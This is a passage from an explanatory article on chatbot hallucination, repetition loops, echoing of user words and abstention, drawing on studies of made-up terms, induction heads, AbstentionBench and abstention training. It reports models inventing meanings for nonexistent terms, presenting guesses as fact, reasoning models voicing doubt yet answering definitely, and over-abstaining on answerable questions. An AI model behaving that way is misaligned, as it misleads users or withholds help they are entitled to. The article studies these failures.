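The collection has about 36,900 terms and 25,500 names. To make a term, Jung and Gonen took a real one from medicine, science or law and replaced half of its words with words from other terms or blends such as "entermolecule". They made names differently, because names often consist of a common phrase and a specific part. For example, "Battle for" occurs in many names of historical events, and adding "Wagner" gives "Battle for Wagner". The same method produced the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival".

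The researchers searched a text collection called Dolma for the made-up terms and names, using four styles of capitalisation. Two fluent English speakers then rated a sample of the items that had no match, alongside rare real examples. They found the made-up terms and names about as plausible as the real ones, although the names were less specific. Some items may still exist, since Dolma's text ends in 2023 and an exact search misses other wordings.

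Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each reply as an abstention or not. On 120 replies, its labels agreed with those of four human judges about as well as the judges' labels agreed with one another. It counted a reply as an abstention even if the reply suggested a spelling mistake, made a cautious guess from the parts of the term, or treated the thing as real but declined to give the requested detail.

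The published rates therefore probably understate how much the models made up. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions closely. Of these, 23 included specific claims about related subjects, and 11 contained something false or non-existent. A chatbot can correctly tell a customer that it knows of no "Run It Back scheme" and then describe another scheme that the shop does not have either.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which models invented an answer when asked whether a thing exists and when asked what it means. It includes other models besides the six small ones tested on the whole collection, and it uses samples of 1,060 terms and 1,200 names.

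| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Names: does it exist? | Names: what does it mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.7 | 33.2 | 22.3 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 35.0 | 29.3 | 28.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 4.7 | 61.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 9.4 | 67.0 | 15.2 | 66.8 |
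| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 47.5 | 86.0 |

The form of the question had its clearest effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers about terms. The model rarely claimed that a made-up term existed, but it explained more than a third of them when asked what they meant. The form of the question made no difference to its answers about names. A made-up film festival may be harder to doubt than a made-up disease, since real festivals have names just as odd and nobody has heard of them all.

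Chatbots invented more answers to questions about a term's origin, its uses or its relation to other terms than to questions about dates and places. Jung and Gonen suggest that this is because almost anything can pass as an explanation, while a question about a date or place requires a particular kind of answer. Customers mostly ask for explanations. Someone who has misremembered the name of an offer will probably write "how does the trade-up guarantee work?" without first asking whether it exists.

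### Differences between models

Across all the questions, 73.3% of Gemma 3 12B's replies contained something invented, compared with 7.3% of Llama 3.1 8B's, although both are fairly small, widely used models. A shop's choice of model could therefore matter more than how its customers phrase their questions.

The models that invented answers least often also abstained more often on common real terms, which Jung and Gonen defined as those with at least 500 matches in Dolma. Their low rate of invention came partly from declining more questions of every sort, which doesn't help a user who asks what a common word like "Bluetooth" means.

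Larger models did not consistently invent fewer answers. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate of invented answers about what terms meant fell from 22.8% in the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to 8.0% in the one with 14 billion, then rose to 13.7% in the one with 32 billion. When asked where made-up events or places were, the largest model invented an answer 43.1% of the time, more often than the smallest. Llama 3's rate for meanings nearly doubled, from 26.4% in the version with 8 billion parameters to 50.9% in the one with 70 billion. Part of the reason may be that larger models have more related facts from which to build an explanation, but Jung and Gonen did not test this.

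Specialist training had mixed effects too. These are the average rates on made-up terms from each model's own field.

| Field | General model | Specialist version |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90.1% | MedGemma 4B: 47.2% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 66.8% | BioMistral 7B: 76.0% |
| Law | Mistral 7B: 63.8% | SaulLM 7B: 89.7% |

SaulLM was trained on more legal text than Mistral, yet it was more likely to explain legal terms that do not exist. Kang and colleagues' work suggests that the further training may have taught SaulLM to explain unfamiliar terms confidently, if it consisted mostly of confident explanations of terms that were new to it. MedGemma's result shows that specialist training can also have the opposite effect.

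The reasoning models in the test were good at recognising that a term did not exist when asked directly whether it did, but they often made up a meaning when asked what it meant. More reasoning did not make this worse. GPT-OSS 20B invented meanings for 54.8% of the terms at the low reasoning setting and 41.0% at the medium one. These figures exclude cases where the model reached its length limit before answering.

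People rarely ask a chatbot about things that do not exist, so the results matter mainly if they carry over to things that are real but rare. To test this, Jung and Gonen compared made-up items with real terms and names that had no more than 15 matches in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and data, abstention rates for made-up items had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare real items, but only 0.322 with those for common items.

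So a model that readily explains "entermolecule chemistry" will probably also attempt an answer about an obscure real disease. The correlation does not show that the answer will be wrong, because the model may have learned something about the disease from those few matches. The test also did not include slang such as "run it back", which is made up of common words.

### Made-up idioms

Invented idioms are easy to make up and hard to identify as fake, because an idiom's meaning often has little to do with its words. In April 2025, Wired reported that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, explained sayings that people had just made up. When a user searched for "you can't lick a badger twice" followed by "meaning", the summary gave the meaning as being unable to trick someone a second time.

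As in PhantomBench, asking what the saying means implies that it exists. The explanation is also a fair guess at what the saying would mean if people used it, and would have been harmless if presented as a guess. Google's system presented it as fact even though it had search results to draw on. The examples that spread online were the funniest ones, so they do not show how often the system explained a made-up saying and how often it declined.

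Chatbots need to be able to guess what unfamiliar expressions mean. A chatbot that refused to interpret any expression it could not find in a dictionary would fail a customer who wants to "run it back". It should work out what she probably wants and check with her before acting. But if it told her that the phrase is an established idiom for ordering a replacement, it would be inventing an answer.

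### Invented words in Irish

Models can also invent words when they write in a language that is scarce in their training text. In *Synthetic Fluency*, Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2025) had two versions of ChatGPT translate three English texts on wind energy, computer processors and synthetic life into Irish. The larger version, GPT-4, produced 21 words that do not exist in Irish, or 0.86 per 1,000 tokens. The smaller one, which the researchers call Mini, produced 52, or 2.14 per 1,000.

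Most of the 73 invented words were nouns, and ten were verbs. For "tends to be", GPT-4 added a correct Irish ending to the English "tend" to give *tendeann*. For "we sequenced", it turned *sraith*, a noun meaning "series", into the verb *shraitheamar*, correctly changing the first consonant and adding the ending for "we". Both are among the six verbs that followed the rules of Irish grammar. The other four broke them, for instance by leaving out a required change after a prefix.

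A model can invent a word this way because it can combine tokens to write new words as well as to read unfamiliar ones, and no list of Irish words limits what it produces. Irish speakers also borrow English words and give them Irish endings, so a learner would have little chance of recognizing that *tendeann* was invented.

Castilho and colleagues chose technical texts that were likely to cause trouble, because general news had produced no invented words in a pilot test. The rates are therefore not typical of Irish translation. They also told the models to translate everything except names, and if an English word remained, they pointed it out and asked for a new translation. This left the models no acceptable way to signal that they lacked a word, which may have caused some of the inventions. A business that translates its help pages could reduce the risk by letting the model keep an English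 term when it has no Irish equivalent.

### Rates for current models

The newest models in Jung and Gonen's test, including Gemini 2.5 and GPT-OSS, date from 2025. Developers have since released several generations of models, and the rates above may not apply to them.

Newer evidence comes from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, May 2026), the published version of the grading argument. Moon reports that it includes a case study of four frontier models, the most capable available, with the threshold stated in the instructions. Unlike Moon's small models, these abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored lower than a program that always abstains.

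That result means each of the four models was wrong in more than a quarter of the answers it gave at the 75% threshold, and in more than a tenth at 90%. A model scores the same as one that always abstains when the share of its answers that are right equals the threshold. Some of these errors may be mistakes learned from the training text rather than inventions. The error rates also depend on how hard the questions are, and a shop's customers mostly ask easier ones.

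The website Live in the Future reports more striking figures, with GPT-5.5 giving about 1.51 confident wrong answers for every right one and "Claude" about 0.63. Taken literally, the first figure means that 60% of GPT-5.5's answers were wrong, which is believable only if the questions were very difficult. "Claude" is also a family of models that differ in how often they abstain. The figures are too uncertain to use for choosing a chatbot.

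People who use a chatbot through its own website or app may see fewer inventions than these tests suggest, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply. Jung and Gonen noticed that searching often helped Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude recognise made-up terms, probably because the search found nothing. They expect it to help less with rare terms that have a few matches, and with languages other than English, where a real term may have no matches. Some organisations also cannot allow web searches, for privacy or security reasons.

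## Copying and repeating text

Chatbots can give a useless reply without inventing anything, by copying text they already have. A chatbot may repeat its own last sentence until it reaches its length limit, echo a customer's word without understanding it, or copy a retrieved passage that shares words with the customer's question but doesn't answer it.

### How a model copies a sequence

Each layer of a language model has many attention units, called heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a kind, called induction heads, that continues repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A occurs again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next. It relies on another head in an earlier layer.

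Suppose a customer writes "the shoogly socket" and the chatbot's reply has got as far as "the sho". If the tokenizer splits "shoogly" into "sho", "og" and "ly", the model has these seven tokens to work with:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | the | sho | og | ly | socket | the | sho |
| Token before it | none | the | sho | og | ly | socket | the |

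1. The earlier head adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector. The vector for "og" at position 3 now also records that "sho" came before it.
2. The induction head starts from the current token, "sho" at position 7, and searches for a token that came after an earlier "sho". It finds "og" at position 3.
3. It raises the score of "og" as the next token.

Once the model has written "og", the same steps lead it to "ly" and then to "socket".

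Adding *s* to a token's score multiplies its odds by *e*ˢ. If "og" starts with a probability of 0.1% and the induction head adds 6 to its score, its odds grow by a factor of about 403 and its probability rises to roughly 29%.

Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by giving a model the same random sequence of tokens twice. Because the order is random, the model cannot predict the repeat from anything it learned in training. Induction heads can copy any tokens, so a model can reproduce "shoogly" correctly even if the word never appeared in its training data. Spelling a word correctly in a reply is therefore not evidence that the model knows what it means.

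The evidence that models depend on induction heads is strongest for small models. Olsson and colleagues switched the heads off in small models, which then made much less use of earlier text. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the test on made-up token sequences. Without these heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted the next token no better than chance, and one with 3 billion did only somewhat better. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

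### What models do when they run out of facts

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied what models do when they run out of correct answers in *From Loops to Oops*. Their main test has 95 questions that each ask for a list of 25 items but have at most 15 well-known answers. One prompt begins "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", so the model has 20 lines left to fill after the five real colours.

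The researchers counted each entry as correct, repeated or invented. They also looked for what they call degenerate text, which follows a fixed pattern with small changes, such as the same sentence with a new name each time. Such text is hard to count entry by entry, so they divided the number of different tokens in a text by the total number. "The red ring the blue ring" has six words, four of them different, so it would score 0.67 if each word were one token. Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens typically scored 0.7 to 0.8. Weaker models' biographies of little-known people fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens.

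Larger models gave more correct answers and repeated themselves less, but they also invented more answers. Longer training had a similar effect. Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, mostly repeated itself after training on 2 to 4 billion tokens, but with further training it gave more correct answers and more invented ones. Fine-tuned models also tended to repeat less and invent more than the same models before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned Llama 3 70B was an exception, as it often stopped early or changed the subject.

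In another test, Ivgi and colleagues asked for lists about made-up subjects, such as the works of a manga artist who does not exist. None of the Pythia models abstained, and invented entries accounted for about 15% of the lists from models with under a billion parameters and over 30% of those from larger ones.

Asking for 25 answers pushes a model to keep answering, so the researchers also removed the number from the prompt. With larger Pythia models, the average number of repeats still fell, from 16.4 to 9.7, and the number of invented answers still rose, from 2.9 to 6.2. Telling fine-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of made nearly all of them invent more answers.

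The same order appeared within single lists, which usually began with correct answers, moved on to invented ones and ended in repeats. Ivgi and colleagues conclude that repetition, degenerate text and invention are "fallback behaviors" for a model that lacks knowledge. Choosing tokens more randomly reduced repetition but increased invention, so a shop that increases randomness to stop loops may get false answers instead, which are harder to notice.

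A model can also get stuck in a loop when it has an answer. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) describes a model that repeated sentences until it reached its length limit on all 27 artificial test inputs, although most of the figures in those sentences were correct and came from the input. The study attributes the repetition to too much fine-tuning on a single format. Ivgi and colleagues tested only missing facts, so their results do not show how a model handles an unfamiliar word.

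### How a loop starts and continues

A loop can start because repeating is the easiest thing to predict. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, show this with a simple calculation. Suppose the training examples make progress with probability 1 − *p* and repeat an earlier step with probability *p*. If the model cannot tell which of *n* possible next steps is the right one, the best it can do is give each of them a probability of

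(1 − *p*)/*n*

Suppose repeating has probability *p* and the remaining probability is split equally among *n* possible new steps. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, repeating gets 0.3 and each new step gets 0.14. A model that always picks the most probable option will repeat itself, then do so again when it faces the same choice. Something similar could happen in a list when many names might come next and the model cannot identify the right one.

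Once a loop has started, each repetition makes the next one more likely. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences and had them always choose the most probable next token. The models began repeating themselves 82% of the time. The researchers then gave the models the same repeated text twice at the start, which prompted them to copy it.

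The two kinds of loop produced identical text but relied on partly different attention heads. In the loops that arose by themselves, many heads each contributed a little. Two heads that were active in both kinds peaked only after the second repetition. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that by then the text contained a pattern to copy. Induction heads may therefore do more to keep a loop going than to start it. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes loops in which attention settles on tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks.

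### Loops in newer models

Newer models still loop, especially on long lists. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked four of Google's Gemma 4 models for lists such as the 88 constellations. In one answer, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then gave "Volans" for the remaining 41. Across eight such prompts, the models looped in 51 of 512 answers. The researchers had chosen prompts that tend to cause loops, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably much lower. None of the 128 answers to prompts for the US states or the chemical elements looped.

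The largest Gemma 4 model looped in 14 of 128 answers and the smallest in 13, but 13 of the largest model's loops occurred when it reasoned before answering. The researchers reduced the loops by changing a few of the models' internal components. When allowed to write more, however, the two larger models often began correcting themselves endlessly over facts they still could not recall.

Studies disagree about whether larger models loop less. Pipis and colleagues tested reasoning models on problems from a school mathematics contest, with randomness turned off. Among Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its answers and the 32-billion-parameter model in 37%. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested many models on 700 tasks likely to cause loops, including long division and logical paradoxes, and found no significant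 link between size and looping. Looping rates in the same Qwen family still fell with size, from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion, but those for Qwen3 stayed close to 30%. Size seems to help in some families but not in others.

Commercial models looped less often on these tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning looped on 4.7% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%. Neither looped on the contest problems that Duan and colleagues used for comparison.

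Recent models seem more likely to invent an answer than to produce obviously broken text, as Ivgi and colleagues' results would suggest. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models impossible coding requests. Of the replies it counted as hallucinations, 1.5% were degenerate, while in 13% the model carried out a different task from the one requested.

A model can also get stuck in a loop when it cannot read a message. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) gave models short generated strings of characters from several writing systems, with no clear request. One DeepSeek model wrote "I'm confused" and "I think I need to stop here", then continued for more than 17,000 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning repeated a line about "ForCanBeConverted", a string that older OpenAI models could not reproduce in Land and Bartolo's test.

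Phi-4-reasoning wrote at least 20,000 tokens in reply to all 200 such strings it was given. GPT-5.4 did so for an estimated 1.3% of strings and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for about 0.03%, both with high reasoning settings. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's cases, hidden reasoning used up the whole token limit, so a customer would have seen no reply. Real customers rarely send such strings, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating these figures as rates for everyday use.

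### Echoing the customer's word

A chatbot can sound as if it understands a customer's word just by copying it. If she writes that her headphones are "cooked", it can reply "Sorry your headphones are cooked" whether it takes the word to mean broken or hot. She will notice the mistake if it then tells her to let the headphones cool down, but not if it only adds "I've passed this on to our team".

The echo also sounds natural because people do the same. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) describes how speakers adapt their language to each other during a conversation, mostly without noticing. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) compared models' replies with human ones and scored how new their tokens were. A lower score means more reuse of earlier words. People scored 0.757. Llama 3 models scored 0.666 to 0.681 before fine-tuning and 0.706 to 0.730 after it, so they reused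 more than people did. The fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B scored 0.760, about the same as people. These scores cover all reused words, most of which are probably ordinary, and do not show whether a model understood them.

There seems to be no direct test of how often a chatbot's repetition of a user's words hides a misunderstanding. But when researchers ask models to explain a message, they find errors that repetition could hide. *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (2026) includes the message "How much djs left?", in which "djs" meant David Jones, an Australian department store. The model took it for a misspelling or an abbreviation to do with discounts. If a chatbot had made the same mistake and replied "Let me check how much djs is left", the customer could not have known from the reply that it had misunderstood.

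Models make similar mistakes when asked to define slang. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) tested them on queer slang. Without context, they tended to give the ordinary meaning of words such as "bear". With rarer terms, they sometimes said they did not know the word, assumed it was a misspelling or made up a meaning. A sentence of context was usually enough to correct them.

A chatbot can make such mistakes visible by putting the message in its own words. If it replies "Sorry your headphones have stopped working", the customer can see how it understood "cooked" and correct it if it is wrong.

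### Copying a passage that does not answer the question

Suppose a customer asks, "Does the two-year guarantee cover refurbished headphones?" The shop's system retrieves a passage that begins "Our two-year guarantee covers headphones bought online or in our shops", and the chatbot repeats it. The sentence may be accurate, but it doesn't mention refurbished products. The customer will probably assume that the guarantee covers them.

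Induction heads could contribute to this mistake. Once the reply contains "two-year guarantee", they can find the same words in the passage and make the words that follow them more likely in the reply. Olsson and colleagues found that some of these heads also seem to match similar tokens, so the wording may not have to be identical. The copying steps do not check whether the passage answers the question, so other parts of the model have to do that.

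None of the experiments above measured how often chatbots make this mistake. Ivgi and colleagues gave their models no documents and left the question of how faithfully models use supplied text to later research. The finance study comes closer, because its models had to write about figures in their input. The looping version mostly copied the figures correctly, while other versions made up plausible ones. Neither study shows whether a model would pick the right passage.

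A program that only checks whether the reply agrees with the document would accept any passage copied from it, so the system must separately check whether the passage answers the question.

### When copying helps

Copying an unfamiliar word is useful when the chatbot asks about it. For example, it might ask, "You said the socket is 'shoogly'. Is it loose, or has it stopped working?" The customer can then see which word caused the problem and choose between two meanings. If the word was a typo, she can see that too. Induction heads allow the model to copy even a newly coined word, although it may fail to reproduce an undertrained token.

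Exact copying also suits policies, where a small change in wording can alter what the customer is entitled to. If the chatbot quotes a sentence from the refund policy and links to the full policy, the customer can read the conditions around that sentence. A simple program can also check that the quotation matches the policy, while checking that a paraphrase is accurate is much harder.

Models usually copy text well, but *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) found that leading models which copied random strings accurately failed on strings that repeated the same character. When given 300 identical characters to copy, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many, sometimes too few, and once none. Such strings are unlikely to appear in ordinary text such as a refund policy.

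A more likely problem is a repetition penalty, a setting that lowers the scores of tokens the model has already used. It can prevent loops, but it also discourages repetition that belongs in the text. At a penalty of 1.30, Lazaridis and colleagues saw "I cannot help with that" turn into "I cannot help with thus". The same penalty ruined much of one model's code, while a penalty of 1.15 did not affect the code in their tests. A refund policy may need the word "refund" in every sentence, so a strong penalty could change its wording. The shop can avoid this by having the model only choose the passage and an ordinary program insert the text.

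## Admitting ignorance and asking for clarification

A chatbot can decline to answer in several ways, some more helpful to the customer than others. Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions about made-up, rare and common terms into five kinds. Suppose a customer asks the electronics shop's chatbot, "When did your Run It Back scheme start?", and the shop has no such scheme. The five kinds of reply might look like this.

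| Kind of abstention | What the chatbot might write |
|---|---|
| Stating uncertainty | "I have no information about a Run It Back scheme." |
| Suggesting a likely typo | "Do you mean our Buy It Back scheme? That started in 2023." |
| Asking for context | "Where did you see this scheme mentioned?" |
| Guessing from the parts | "I don't know it, but the name suggests a way to replace a product." |
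| Declining while assuming that it exists | "I don't have a start date for the Run It Back scheme." |

The last reply misleads the customer, who will conclude that the scheme exists. The same kind of reply can be correct when the thing is real, for instance if someone asks where a common disease "took place". Jung and Gonen found that such replies made up a larger share of abstentions on common terms than on rare or made-up ones.

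Suggesting a typo is also risky, because the "Buy It Back" scheme may not exist either. Jung and Gonen found false claims in 11 of 64 abstentions (17.2%), but with so few replies the true share could plausibly be between about 10% and 28%.

A chatbot can also wrongly deny that something exists. For example, it might tell a customer that headphones launched last week do not exist. *DeclineCraft* (2026) drew its unanswerable questions from pages newer than a set date. The models denied the premise in 32.4% of their replies to these questions without retrieval, and in 13.8% with a single round of retrieval.

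### AbstentionBench

Questions about made-up terms are only one kind that a chatbot should decline. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 collections with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. It groups the unanswerable questions into six kinds, illustrated below with questions a shop's customers might ask.

| Kind of question | Example |
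|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | "What will headphones cost in 2050?" |
| False premise | "Why did you stop selling headphones?" (The shop still sells them.) |
| The answer may have changed since training | "Which is the newest model?" |
| Subjective | "Which colour looks best?" |
| Missing facts | "I'm paying in six instalments. How much is each one?" |
| Unclear intention | "Can you run it back?" |

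Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each reply abstained, and it was right for 88% of a human-labelled sample. It counted a plain "I don't know" as an abstention, along with expressions of doubt, caveats and partial answers. It made enough errors that small differences between models mean little.

The models abstained on nearly every question in one dataset of unanswerable questions, but on almost none in a medical dataset where the patient's details were incomplete. Model size made hardly any difference, as Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

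Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science questions, which such models train on most. The researchers made many of these questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. The reasoning models often made up the missing facts. Some expressed doubt in their intermediate steps but still gave a definite answer, much like the models Liu and colleagues tested on unsolvable problems.

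Allowing one of these models to reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed, and Jung and Gonen found that GPT-OSS 20B invented less with more reasoning. The effect probably depends on what the training rewarded. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this in Tülu 3, a model whose developers published a version after each stage of fine-tuning. Abstention improved in most categories while the model learned from example replies and human preferences, then declined when it was rewarded for answers that a program could check.

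An instruction describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many more needless abstentions. A shop can add such an instruction without retraining the model.

### Why an abstention rate says little

A chatbot can also over-abstain, which means declining questions it could have answered. Over-abstention does not show up in the overall abstention rate. Suppose three chatbots each receive 50 questions that the shop's documents answer and 50 that they do not.

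| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines unanswerable questions | 38 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Declines answerable questions | 2 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Abstention rate | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Precision: share of abstentions that were right | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Recall: share of unanswerable questions declined | 76% | 40% | 100% |
| F1 score | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

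Chatbots A and B have the same abstention rate, but B declines answerable and unanswerable questions equally often, which is no better than choosing at random. The F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), distinguishes A from B. But chatbot C, which never answers anything, also gets a higher F1 score than B.

The AbstentionBench models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 194 multiple-choice questions based on findings from Arctic research papers. Each question had four answers and an option to abstain. In one version, one of the four answers was right. In the other, the researchers replaced the right answer with another wrong one, so the model should have abstained. Eight models answered both versions three times with a high reasoning setting. The values in the last column below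 are approximate and derived from the study's other scores.

| Model | Abstained, right answer offered | Abstained, right answer removed | Chose the right answer when offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 40% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 56% |
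| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |

ChatGPT Astra abstained on 74.1% of the questions when the right answer was removed, but it also abstained on 63.0% when the right answer was there. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. After a correction for testing eight models, the increase was statistically significant only for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

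The small increases do not prove that the models are careless. A model that never learned the finding cannot tell whether the right answer is on the list, so it has reason to abstain in both versions. A response that Wilcox and colleagues call a "false abstention" may therefore be an admission of ignorance.

Whether ChatGPT Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol did better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Across both versions, Astra gave about 17% right and 14% wrong answers, while Sol gave about 29% right and 70% wrong. Astra scores higher if a wrong answer subtracts more than about a fifth of what a right answer adds. But language models wrote and checked the questions, with no expert review, and customer conversations rarely include an explicit option to abstain.

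*SAGE-QA* (2026) tested a situation closer to that of a chatbot that reads a shop's documents. It gave models passages with questions, some of which the passages did not answer. Leading commercial models still answered 8.5 to 11.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 29 to 51% for open models without further training. After fine-tuning on the task, three open models made this error less often and also declined fewer questions that the passages did answer.

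### Teaching a model to abstain

In the simplest training method, developers ask the model each training question, replace the target reply with "I don't know" where its answers are wrong, and fine-tune the model on the new examples. *TIAR* (2026) names R-Tuning and Alignment for Honesty as such methods. Developers have to give the "I don't know" label to the questions the model really cannot answer, as Kang and colleagues' experiment showed. The labels also describe the model as it was before training, so they can become wrong if it later learns more or gains access to the shop's stock system.

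Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each reply, not such labels. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an expression of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. Training then compares several replies to the same question and increases the likelihood of those that score above the group's average. It therefore encourages expressions of uncertainty when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones.

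| Replies to the same question | Average score | Effect on abstention |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong, one abstention | −0.5 | Encouraged |
| One right, one abstention | 0.5 | Discouraged |
| One right, one wrong, one abstention | 0 | None |

If abstentions and wrong answers scored the same, the model would learn nothing from a group containing only those two, while a group that mixed abstentions with correct answers would still discourage abstention. In *TruthRL*'s experiments, abstention fell almost to zero with this two-way score but persisted with the three-way score.

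Three-way scores worked less well for other researchers. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention collapse", in which groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions dominate what the model learns about abstaining. Most groups are like this when the questions are hard. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstention reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. So the size of the reward matters, and a value that works for one model may badly harm another.

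### Training models to fail gracefully

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the collapse and a way to avoid it. The reward is 1 for success, 0 for an error and *c*, a value between 0 and 1, for a safe fallback. The fallback can be saying "I don't know", undoing a change or handing the task to another model. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward for answering is *p*, so the fallback is better whenever *p* is below *c*. This is the grading rule from Kalai and colleagues in another form.

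Let *p*_S, *p*_F and *p*_E be the probabilities of success, fallback and error. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward:

*p*_S + *c* *p*_F

Once a model abstains 99.9% of the time, nearly all the replies it generates during training are abstentions, so there is almost nothing to compare them with. Arora, Liu and colleagues prove that training's adjustments to the model shrink towards zero as the probability of any one outcome approaches 100%. Further training therefore barely changes a model that has learned to abstain on everything.

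Their method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − *c*) ln *p*_S + *c* ln(1 − *p*_E)

Suppose *c* is 0.4 and a model that nearly always abstains doubles its success rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, with no extra errors. The average reward rises by only 0.0006, but the new quantity rises by 0.6 × ln 2, or about 0.42. Rare successes therefore still strongly influence training.

The researchers first tried this in a maze, where a small program could either solve the maze or retreat to a safe square that was easy to reach. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the program stopped using the safe square when the reward for it was 0.1, and always retreated there when the reward was 0.3 or higher. It kept doing some of both only when the reward was around 0.2, and then it soon stopped improving. GracefulRL worked across a much wider range of rewards.

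They then trained two small Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with five values of *c*, each paired with its own sentence in the prompt, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" for 0.8. After training, changing the sentence changed how cautious the model was. Moon's small models had hardly responded to a stated threshold, but most of them had no training that connected the wording to a reward.

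The main result comes from AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest. At the most cautious setting, the model with 4 billion parameters gave wrong answers to 8.9% of the problems, compared with 79.1% when it had to answer every problem. Its share of correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. However, it solved at most about 18% of the problems, so it declined to answer at least 73%, and at least a third of the answers it gave were wrong. The gain is still large, because most of the answers it withheld would have been wrong.

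At a given error rate, GracefulRL also got more right answers than a model that was trained to state its confidence and had its low-confidence answers withheld. GracefulRL's written reasoning often gave a sensible reason for stopping. In a problem about marbles, it got a fraction where only a whole number was possible, wrote that it might have made a mistake, and answered "I don't know".

The evidence that this caution carries over to other subjects is weaker. On a sample of AbstentionBench, the mathematics model's average F1 score rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for a standard Qwen3 model of the same size. However, the researchers identified GracefulRL's abstentions by the exact words "I don't know" but used a language model to judge the standard model's replies. Also, 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable, so a program that always abstained would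 score about 0.62 on the whole sample. Comparing that figure with 0.677 is rough because the published scores are averages over 20 collections, but it does make the model's result less impressive.

In Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, rewarding caution even helped a model solve more puzzles. With a reward for playing safe (*c* = 0.5), it solved 77.4% of the puzzles and hit a mine or made an invalid move in 6.0%. Without the reward, the figures were 67.4% and 17.0%. The researchers suspect that cautious moves led to positions that were easier to finish.

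The method takes a lot of computing power. It has to try many replies to each problem, and the larger mathematics model needed 16 high-end graphics processors. In the maze, training at *c* = 0.8 collapsed again even with 32 attempts per update, but not with 64. Arora, Liu and colleagues did not test long tasks or programs that write code, and they note that a suitable fallback can be hard to define. For example, a shop would have to decide whether passing every refund question to staff counts as a safe fallback or as a failure.

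### When to ask instead

AbstentionBench counts a clarifying question such as "Do you want a new pair or a refund?" as an abstention, just like "I can't help with that," even though the question lets the customer continue the conversation.

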